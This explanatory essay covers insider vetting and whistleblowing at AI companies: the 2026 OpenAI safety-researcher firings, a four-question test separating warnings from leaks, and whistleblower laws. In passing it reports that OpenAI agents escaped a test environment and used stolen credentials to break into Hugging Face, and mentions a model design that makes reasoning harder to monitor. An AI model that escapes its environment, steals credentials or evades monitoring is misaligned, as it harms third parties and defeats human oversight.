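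The US government relied more on warnings than regulation in 2026. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Defense Department's conflict with the company. He was presenting one side of a dispute, and "ties" can mean anything from a secret employer to a relative. In October, the Director of National Intelligence said companies needed to be wary of both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. CISA's revised insider threat guide is advisory, and no federal rule seems to require AI companies to vet their employees.

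Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve if the strictest checks depend on access, as suggested for remote applicants. Under RAND's level 3 limits, at most 170 people could run their own code on the weights or copy them, few enough for a company to pay for quick screening. Research secrets are harder to protect by vetting because most of the people who do the research know them. A company would have to screen a large part of its technical staff or split the work so finely that each person knew very little of it.

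## Staff who raise warnings, and disputes over leaks

The staff whom companies vet as a possible source of danger are also often the first to notice one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes these details to a letter by House Democrats, who relied on press reports.

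### What employees notice

On October 29, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This result is useful, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. The two employees had complained about missing monitoring, a problem that the missing monitors could not have detected.

Monitoring software looks for events that someone thought of in advance, so it is much less likely to show that managers skipped a test or that a company's public statement is untrue. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to OpenAI from members of Congress Warren and Trahan. In July 2024, employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, and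 five senators then asked the company for details, Whistleblower Network News reported. Neither warning required a stolen password or an unusual download, so software that looks for misuse would have had little to detect.

Employees can also be wrong. An engineer who sees only one part of a system may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. A warning is a reason to check, but checking usually requires someone to look at internal information, which is how disputes over leaks start.

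### When a warning becomes a leak

Suppose Mara discovers that a server holding model weights still accepts logins from contractors who left months ago. She writes a two-page memo that names the server and lists the accounts. The security team could use it to close the gap, and a thief could use it to get in. The memo is the same in both cases, so its contents alone can't show whether passing it on is a warning or a breach. Four questions, asked in order, separate the possibilities:

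1. Did the information leave the company? If Mara sends the memo only to her manager, the security team or the board, she has made an internal report. She may still break a rule, for instance by posting it where hundreds of colleagues can read it.
2. If it left, had someone with the authority to do so approved this recipient and this kind of material beforehand? If so, it is an authorised exchange, such as a company's work with outside assessors.
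3. If nobody approved it, does a law protect this person in telling this recipient about this subject? If so, it is a protected disclosure, and the company's consent doesn't matter.
4. If the answer is still no, it is a leak. Did Mara want someone to profit from the secret? Selling the memo to a rival could be a crime of the kind for which a jury convicted Linwei Ding. Giving it to a reporter to warn the public is more likely to cost her the job and bring a lawsuit.

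Good intentions matter little until the last question. An engineer who sends secrets to a trusted safety researcher without permission has leaked them, even if the researcher only wants to help. This standard is harsh, but a company can check recipients and approvals more easily than motives. The second question causes the most trouble because permission at AI companies is often given verbally or assumed from what colleagues do.

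### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable future AI. By his account, he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to protect model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, especially China's. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. HR then gave him an official warning and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

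The main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document, a brainstorming paper on safety, with outside researchers about six months earlier. OpenAI considered part of it confidential. Aschenbrenner says that he had removed the sensitive parts and that colleagues often shared such papers. He also says the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. That July, OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

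The memo was an internal report to the board, which exists to supervise management, so it is hard to see how telling the board about weak security could be misconduct. Whether the brainstorming paper was a leak depends on what OpenAI permitted at the time, which outsiders don't know. Even if the paper was a leak, OpenAI could have been wrong to hold the memo against him. The evidence that OpenAI held the memo against him is his own recollection of what he was told.

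### The three dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Reports the next day suggested that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times, 2026).

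Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. In separate posts, Korbak and Wang described the reasons OpenAI had given them.

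| Researcher | Disputed conduct | The researcher's account | Evidence that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and tried to follow policies as they then stood | His messages, and the policies on the dates he sent them |
| Balesni | No specific reason made public | He worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | What he sent, and what his managers knew |
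| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes | Mailbox logs and her requests to IT |

OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had fired them for a "breach of trust". Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied retaliation and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not specify them or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

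OpenAI's claim to have "clear policies" is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was developing internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. The two accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential files but no settled rule for working with an investigator it had invited, in which case the dispute is about which rule applied.

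Wang's case should be the easiest to check. If her account is right, the company left her with access she had asked it to remove, and she reported her mistake at once. Punishing her would discourage the prompt self-reporting that helps a company after a phishing attack.

#### The suspected leak of a model design

On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a design that supposedly makes OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight of its AI agents. Such information is sensitive because competitors could learn how the model works, and the public could learn that the model's reasoning may be harder to check.

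OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the article's source and say it damaged their work on an agreement between companies to limit such designs. Denying that they were the article's source doesn't rule out a leak over Signal, but they also say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

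OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many careful people use this setting, which deletes messages after a chosen time, in case someone steals their phone. Having it on isn't evidence of a leak, but it may have deleted messages that could have cleared the researchers. Contact with Redwood isn't suspicious in itself either. According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI had cited Redwood's assessment of the Hugging Face incident, alongside METR's, in its reply to Congress. That doesn't show that anyone had approved these chats.

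The dismissals came about a week before the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, not after it, as Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI staff had found the recorder the day before the dismissals became public, so the company may have been unusually worried about leaks that week. No public evidence connects the cases.

#### Questions from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, Constantin reported. The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", though whether they were whistleblowers is part of the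 dispute.

The central facts are still unknown: what information left the company, whether anyone had approved sharing it, and whether OpenAI would have treated a less outspoken employee the same way. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its evidence. The researchers have given more verifiable detail, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome. The public record therefore does not establish either retaliation or the clear breach that OpenAI describes.

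### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the US law that most directly addresses this situation. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety plan that covers the security of unreleased model weights. An employee who finds that the company isn't following its plan could report a violation without having to claim that there is a catastrophic risk.

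SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Mara runs training jobs, so she probably isn't covered, even though she found the problem. She could instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53.

| Law | People covered | Subject of the report | Protected recipients |
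| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks, not contractors | Catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Public authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and many individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies |
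| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' workers, paid and unpaid trainees, applicants, former workers | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Internal channels, authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US federal law) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, dangers to public safety or national security, and security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal authorities, Congress, managers |

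Contractors are the largest gap in California's protections. Jonas, the freelancer who tests models from home in the earlier example, gets no protection from SB 53, though he might be the only person who notices that a model behaves dangerously. A paid intern normally counts as an employee but is protected only if the job involves the relevant risks. An unpaid intern's position is weaker. The EU directive explicitly covers all three groups, but member states apply it through their own laws, and it probably wouldn't help someone who works for a US company in San Francisco.

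The EU rules also give the most protection to workers who go public. A worker who tells the press can be protected if earlier reports led to no suitable action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for going to the press.

A federal law on trade secrets already protects anyone, including contractors, from civil liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover losing a job over the disclosure.

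Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would come closest to covering Mara's memo, because a server that accepts old logins is a security gap that could let someone steal a model. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025, and in October 2026 House Democrats were still asking OpenAI, by letter, for a voluntary promise.

None of the American laws in the table lists an outside safety organisation as a protected recipient. If Korbak sent METR something OpenAI had not approved, SB 53 would probably not protect that message, though it could still protect earlier warnings to managers. An employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. This standard is demanding, so the reason OpenAI gave each researcher could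 matter a great deal in court.

### Does secrecy silence warnings?

An employee who reports a danger takes a personal risk for a benefit that mostly goes to other people. Broad confidentiality agreements increase that risk, because almost any useful warning contains something confidential. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

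Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI risks. Korbak and colleagues describe the same fear after their own dismissals. These accounts come from former employees with a complaint, and no one has measured how many warnings staff kept to themselves.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the fear could matter. Suppose only five people know about a dangerous flaw because the company keeps projects apart. If each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 83 percent. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10 percent, it falls to about 41 percent. If 50 people knew, even a 10 percent chance each would make a report almost certain. A company that divides knowledge into small groups may therefore have more reason than others to make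 reporting safe.

The opposing argument is that open channels give thieves cover. An engineer who plans to steal needs an excuse to hold sensitive files and talk privately to outsiders, and safety work can provide one for both. An employee with a record of safety complaints would have a better excuse for holding files than Ding did. Managers may also hesitate to act on good evidence if every dismissal of a critic looks like retaliation.

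This is a good objection to letting staff decide what to share and with whom, but a much weaker one to a channel with a fixed recipient. The right to send a memo to the attorney general doesn't help someone who wants to sell weights to a rival. A warning also rarely needs terabytes of data, so a company can let staff send text to an assessor and still block large transfers. The hard cases are secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a new model design.

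### Remedies

OpenAI had some internal channels for raising concerns by 2024, including an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. Such a channel helps when a manager is the problem, but it helps less when the whole leadership disagrees with the warning. It is also harder to stay anonymous when only five people could have known the information reported.

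**Named outside recipients.** The 2024 open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, called for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A company could choose such an organisation in advance, sign a confidentiality agreement with it and tell all staff, contractors and interns how to reach it. That would make clear who may receive a warning, but it would not have resolved Korbak's case, because METR was already an approved recipient and the dispute was about how he communicated with it.

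Anyone who receives confidential information can also leak it or have it stolen. On September 12, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. This access would make evaluators less dependent on what staff send them, but they would need the same security checks as employees.

A company could keep a short written record of which employee may discuss which subjects with which outsider, through which app and until when. Korbak and colleagues ask for something similar, a clear statement of how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The record would take little effort to keep, and either side could use it to show whether the employee stayed within the permission. If OpenAI had kept such records, much of the dispute over Korbak and Balesni would probably be a matter of comparing messages with the written permissions. Requiring staff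 to use an app that keeps messages would also help, by preserving the messages needed for that comparison.

Because the company writes the permission, it can refuse the exchange that would embarrass it, or take weeks to answer during an emergency. Written permissions therefore can't replace the legal right to go to an authority without asking the company.

**Independent review of dismissals.** When OpenAI suspects a leak, it needs to be able to close an account within minutes, without waiting for a review. A dismissal can wait a little longer, so someone outside the chain of command, such as a retired judge, could first see the evidence in confidence. The reviewer would assess only whether OpenAI would have fired an employee who shared the same information but had never criticised the company. This would require records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

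A board committee is a weaker choice because its members may be involved. Balesni, for instance, says he discussed his work with board members. The reviewer must also be able to publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets, or outsiders would know no more than they do now. Of the three remedies, only this review would still help when the company's own rules are the problem. Contractors should have it too, since a supplier can end their work without calling it a dismissal.
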